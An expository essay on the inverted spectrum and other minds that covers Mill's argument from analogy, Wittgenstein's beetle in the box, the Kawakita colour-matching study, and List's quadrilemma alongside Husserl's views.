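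Real colours are less evenly arranged. English speakers have an everyday word for pale red, "pink", but none for pale green. Oxford University Press's *Essay 5.2 The Philosophical Problem of "Inverted Qualia"* discusses whether people's responses to pink might reveal whose colour qualia are inverted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* point out that even if they would in principle, the difference in behaviour might be too subtle to notice.

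Representationalists can rule out such a swap if Ana and Ben see the tomato as the same colour. A believer in narrow qualia has to accept that Ana may be unable to tell, from anything Ben says or does, which quality he has.

Ana may then wonder whether Ben has any such quality at all, which is the *problem of other minds*. This second doubt does not follow from the first, just as a lock that opens with several different keys may still not open without one. Ana must also assume that a zombie would behave exactly as Ben does. If she assumes this and Ben's behaviour is her only evidence, she cannot rule out that he is a zombie.

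### The argument from analogy

John Stuart Mill gave the traditional answer to how we know that other people have experiences in 1865. Ana has found that when she touches a hot pan, she feels pain and then pulls her hand away. Ben has a body like hers, and he also pulls his hand away when he touches one. She concludes by analogy that he felt pain in between.

But Ana has observed the link between pans and pain in only one person, herself. She is like someone who opens one tin from a shelf of unlabelled tins, finds peaches, and concludes that they all contain peaches. She also can't check her conclusion, because she can't observe anyone else's pain directly.

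Still, if all the tins came from the same factory on the same day, it would be odd if only hers held peaches. Ben's nerves and brain work much like Ana's. Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains* describes an experiment in which Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels recorded activity in the visual areas of 15 people's brains while showing them reds, greens and yellows. The responses varied little from person to person, and the researchers could predict from someone's brain activity which colour she was looking at. Bartels added that this does not show how it feels to see red. The similarity still makes it harder to explain why Ana alone should feel anything. The argument from analogy therefore makes it reasonable, though not certain, for her to conclude that other minds exist.

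Ana might argue instead that pain best explains Ben's behaviour, since he pulls his hand away *because* it hurts. This is a good argument for someone who thinks feelings affect behaviour. But she cannot use it to work out which colour quality Ben has if either quality would lead him to say "red". And if she thinks a zombie would pull its hand away just as fast, she cannot use it to show that he feels anything. So the less qualia affect what people do, the harder it is to know about anyone else's.

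On Husserl's account, Ana ordinarily sees that Ben is hurt, so she does not have to start from a sensation that only she knows and then attribute it to him. Ludwig Wittgenstein attacked that starting point. If I know what "pain" means only from my own case, he asked, "how can I generalize the *one* case so irresponsibly?"

### The beetle in the box

The question comes from §293 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In the same section he imagines that everyone has a box with something in it that they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and each person says that he knows what a beetle is only by looking at his own. The boxes might contain different things, or things that keep changing, and some might be empty. Wittgenstein concludes that if these people nevertheless have a use for the word "beetle", they are not using it as the name of the thing in the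 box, which "cancels out, whatever it is".

Wittgenstein's beetle example shows that the English word "red" does not name a private quality. Ana and Ben use the word in the same way although, by hypothesis, the private qualities of their experiences differ. They both see the same tomato, and they correct a child who calls it green by pointing to it again. Wittgenstein agrees on this point with Husserl, who holds that the red people talk about is on the tomato.

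The example does not show that the boxes are empty. In §304, Wittgenstein denied both that a sensation is a something and that it is a nothing. His conclusion in §293 that the thing in the box drops out is also conditional on our thinking of a word like "pain" as the name of an object that each person inspects privately. Someone can accept all this and still think that seeing red has a quality she cannot put into words. She then has to explain what she means when she wonders whether Ben has *this* quality. If she says that tomatoes may look to him as grass looks to her, she has explained it in public words and the question seems to make sense, but she has not found a way to answer it.

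### Comparing 93 colours

In Wittgenstein's thought experiment, each person has a beetle in a box that only they can look into. If each person had 93 beetles and could say how alike any two of their own were, people could compare their collections without looking into each other's boxes. *Is my "red" your "red"?* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison with colours. It uses "qualia" in the broad sense and leaves open whether experience also has an aspect that nobody can communicate.

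The researchers asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of them probably red-green colour-blind, to judge online how different pairs of colours looked. Since 93 colours make 4,371 pairs (including each colour with itself) and nobody judged more than 162, they pooled the answers of groups of 128 people. They then used the pooled answers to estimate how far apart any two colours were for each group.

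A computer then had to match the 93 colours of one group with those of another using only these distances, without knowing which colour was which. Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, write the basic task as finding the matching π that makes this sum as small as possible:

L(π) = Σ (D¹(i, j) − D²(π(i), π(j)))²

Here D¹(i, j) is the distance between colours *i* and *j* in the first group, and D² is the distance between their proposed partners in the second. Kawakita and colleagues used a version that gives each possible match a probability. They waited until the matching was finished to check whether the computer had matched each colour with itself. If tomatoes looked to one group the way grass looks to the other, the computer might have matched red with green.

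They repeated each comparison with 20 random pairs of groups, and the averages were as follows.

| Groups compared | Same colour ranked first | Same colour in top three | Same colour in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The matching in the third row failed even though the two sets of distances were fairly similar. In one example their correlation was 0.66, compared with 0.88 for two typical groups. An ordinary comparison, which pairs one group's red with the other's in advance, would have shown substantial agreement. The matching probably failed because reds and greens lie close together for colour-blind people.

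### Why matching does not settle the question

The method cannot detect a swap that leaves every distance unchanged. In the circle of eight hues, matching red with green, orange with lime and purple with turquoise makes the sum zero, just as the correct matching does. Xu and Kanan prove that no amount of data or computing power is enough to tell which of two such matchings is correct. When they simulated nine evenly spaced hues on a regular colour circle, searching 64 times as much did not improve the results. Adding more hues to the circle does not help either, but including paler and darker colours does. The set of 93 colours avoids the problem under the models of colour they tested. People's actual judgements of nine hues were also uneven enough for the computer to find the correct matching. So the success of Kawakita and colleagues is evidence against a wholesale swap between two groups,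 at least if people's judgements reflect how colours look to them.

Matching pooled answers do not rule out a swap between two individuals. If half of all people were inverted, two random groups of 128 would each contain about 64 of them, and the groups' pooled answers would still match. Kawakita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare individuals, and estimate that doing so would require more than 4,000 judgements from each person.

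Even if Ana and Ben matched perfectly, Ben's 93 qualities might be unlike any that Ana has experienced and yet differ from one another exactly as hers do, just as a tune keeps its pattern in another key. In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, Allen objects to inferring the same experience from the same structure. The objection applies more to some of the news coverage than to the study, because Kawakita and colleagues say that a matching structure is only a necessary condition for the same experiences.

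Large language models give a reason for caution about inferring similar experience from similar structure. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures of humans and large language models* reports that the colour similarities produced by GPT-4 matched those of people with typical colour vision but not those of colour-blind people. If similar structure were enough for similar experience, GPT-4's experience of colour would be closer to a typical viewer's than a colour-blind person's is. Kawakita and colleagues do not draw this conclusion or claim that language models are conscious.

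The result also suggests that the human participants may have relied partly on what they knew about colour words. They cannot have relied on that alone, because colour-blind people know the same words but answered differently.

So people can communicate much more about their experience than the beetle example suggests, even if they cannot say what red is like in itself. The only part of a quale that might be private is whatever could differ while all the similarities stayed the same. That part leaves the inverted spectrum possible, but it gives Ana little reason to doubt that Ben sees colours at all.

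### Solipsism and realism in the *Tractatus*

Wittgenstein had taken a different approach to solipsism in his first book, the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), where he wrote that solipsism, strictly carried out, "coincides with pure realism" (5.64). He compared the self to an eye. Ana sees the tomato and the table but not the eye she sees them with, and nothing in what she sees shows that an eye sees it. Similarly, if she wrote a book called *The World as I Found It*, she could include her body but not the "I" that found everything.

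A solipsist says that the world is *my* world. But if she is consistent, she finds no "I" in that world for the rest to belong to. Wittgenstein wrote that the "I" shrinks to a point without extension, and the reality co-ordinated with it remains. So she counts the tomato and the table among the things that exist, just as a realist does.

This is convincing for tomatoes, since calling one "mine" in this sense changes nothing about it, but it is less convincing for people. The realist thinks the tomato also appears to Ben, and it is unclear how a strict solipsist could include this on her list. She can include Ben's body and what he says, but if she has no place for her own "I", she has none for his. Husserl also held that the transcendental "I" is not one more thing in the world, but he thought there are many such subjects, each of whom experiences the world through a living body.

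### List's quadrilemma

In *A quadrilemma for theories of consciousness*, List (2023) discusses the difficulty of finding a place for both Ana's point of view and Ben's. List argues that the following four claims are each plausible but cannot all be true.

- First-person realism: each conscious subject has first-personal facts of her own, such as "I am in pain".
- Non-solipsism: I am not the only real subject of experience.
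- Non-fragmentation: all the facts that hold in a world can hold together.
- One world: reality contains only a single world.

Suppose Ana is looking at a tomato and seeing red, while Ben has his eyes shut and is not seeing red. Non-solipsism implies that both are real subjects. First-person realism implies that there is a fact Ana could state as "I am seeing red" and another Ben could state as "I am not seeing red". If there is only one world, both facts belong to it, and non-fragmentation implies that they can hold together. But "I am seeing red" and "I am not seeing red" cannot both be true for anyone, so at least one of the four claims is false.

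One might object that "I" refers to different people here. Ana is seeing red and Ben is not, and those facts do not conflict. List replies that these are third-personal facts, which hold no matter who considers them. If I am Ana, they leave out the fact that I am Ana. Putting "from Ana's perspective" in front of "I am seeing red" does not help, because it is also true for Ben that things are this way from Ana's perspective. List quotes Thomas Nagel, who wrote in 1965 that a complete description of the world without words like "I" would include everything about him except "the fact that I am Thomas Nagel".

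The reply shows that someone could know every third-personal fact and still not know who she is. It is less clear that she lacks a further fact about reality. "It is raining here" can be true in London and false in Cairo without making the weather incoherent or requiring two worlds. Likewise, "I am seeing red" might be true relative to Ana and false relative to Ben. In *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, DeBrota and List (2026) allow for this sort of answer by adding a thesis they call "non-relationalism", which a philosopher can also give up.

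The quadrilemma does not depend on narrow qualia. The coffee drinker who rejects them still thinks that she is the one tasting the coffee, so she too has to decide whether that is a special kind of fact. A philosopher who takes the difference between "I" and "you" to be part of what exists can therefore face a threat of solipsism without believing in any private quality.

### The cost of each way out

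Most physicalists and dualists give up first-person realism, whether or not they say so. On their view, if Ana thinks "I am seeing red" and Ben thinks "Ana is seeing red", both thoughts concern the same fact. The drawback is that this leaves open a question that the philosopher Benj Hellie calls "vertiginous": of all the subjects in the world, why is this one me? A full list of who experiences what does not answer it. Someone who finds the question empty will consider this a very minor drawback.

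Caspar Hare gives up non-solipsism. In his theory, *egocentric presentism*, other creatures can be in pain in the sense that they function as creatures in pain do, but only one creature's experiences are *present*. Comparing his own pain with another person's, Hare writes, "Mine is present and his is absent". He admits that it is "amazing and weird" that sentient creatures lived and died for millions of years with no present experiences, until one unexceptional creature, Caspar Hare, came into being. List grants that no experiment can refute such a view, but he rejects it on grounds of symmetry, since nothing else about Hare suggests that the universe would be arranged around him.

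In 2005 Kit Fine described, without endorsing it, a view that gives up non-fragmentation. On this view, reality contains both Ana's fact and Ben's fact, although the two cannot hold together. Each person's facts form a coherent fragment, but the fragments do not form a coherent whole. The view treats Ana and Ben equally. However, philosophers normally call a world impossible if it contains facts that cannot hold together, so anyone who accepts the view has to revise what she means by a world.

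List tentatively prefers to give up the claim that there is only one world. In *The many-worlds theory of consciousness*, List (2022) starts from another line of the *Tractatus*, that the world is everything that is the case. A *third-personal world*, ω, is everything that is the case regardless of who considers it, including what Ana's brain is doing and what Ben says. Adding a subject's perspective, π, gives a *first-personally centred world*, ⟨ω, π⟩. Ana's world and Ben's world share the same ω, so the same tomato is on the table in both. They differ in π, because "I am seeing red" is true in hers but not in his. The perspective is like the dot on a map that marks where you are, except that it must specify everything about how things are for you.

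List adds that all these centred worlds are real, but only one is present to each subject. List models this view on David Lewis's theory of possible worlds, in which every possible world is as real as ours. On this view, Ben's experiences are as real as Ana's, but she cannot have them because they belong to a world that is not present to her.

This avoids metaphysical solipsism by assuming that Ben's centred world is real, but it gives Ana no new evidence that it is. List says that attributing experiences to other people always involves "an inferential leap of faith". The inverted spectrum also remains an open question, because the same ω might or might not be able to go with a π in which Ben's colours are swapped. List leaves it to scientific theories of consciousness to say which perspectives can go with which third-personal worlds. A serious drawback is that Ana and Ben can sit at the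 same table and still, in an important sense, live in different worlds.

### Husserl and the four claims

DeBrota and List find something close to their own approach in Husserl, whom they describe as starting from first-personal facts and reaching objective ones by asking what stays the same when the perspective changes. This fits his account of physics well, since physicists abstract from how things look to anyone in particular, but it fits the lifeworld less well. When Ana sees a red, ripe tomato within reach, she takes it to be there for Ben too, without first setting aside her own point of view.

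Husserl died long before List stated the four claims, so we can only compare his views with them. He would have accepted non-solipsism. He also accepted one world, arguing in §60 of *Cartesian Meditations* that there can be only one objective world, to which all subjects belong. He would have agreed with much of first-person realism too, since he insisted that no one can have another person's experience as that person has it.

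Husserl could avoid the contradiction by denying that "I am seeing red" is an item in the world alongside the tomato. On his view, Ana's seeing is how part of the world appears to her, and the same part would appear to Ben if he opened his eyes. Their perspectives need not fit together as pieces of one description, just as the front and back of a die need not be visible from one chair. Husserl holds that objectivity already involves other people, so he does not need a second world to account for Ben.

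List could reply that Husserl has only moved the problem. If Ana and Ben are both transcendental subjects, and transcendental subjects are not things in the world, then reality includes more than the world, and we can ask again whether all of it fits together. Husserl could answer that nobody can survey all subjects from outside, since each of us meets the others only from our own perspective. This answer is consistent with the rest of his philosophy, but it largely rejects List's question instead of answering it.

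The difference between Ana's experience and Ben's remains on either view. After Ben opens his eyes, she may still wonder whether the tomato's red looks the same to him. On Husserl's account, she already experiences him as looking at the same tomato when she wonders this, whereas if she starts from private qualia, she first has to establish that anyone else is looking.
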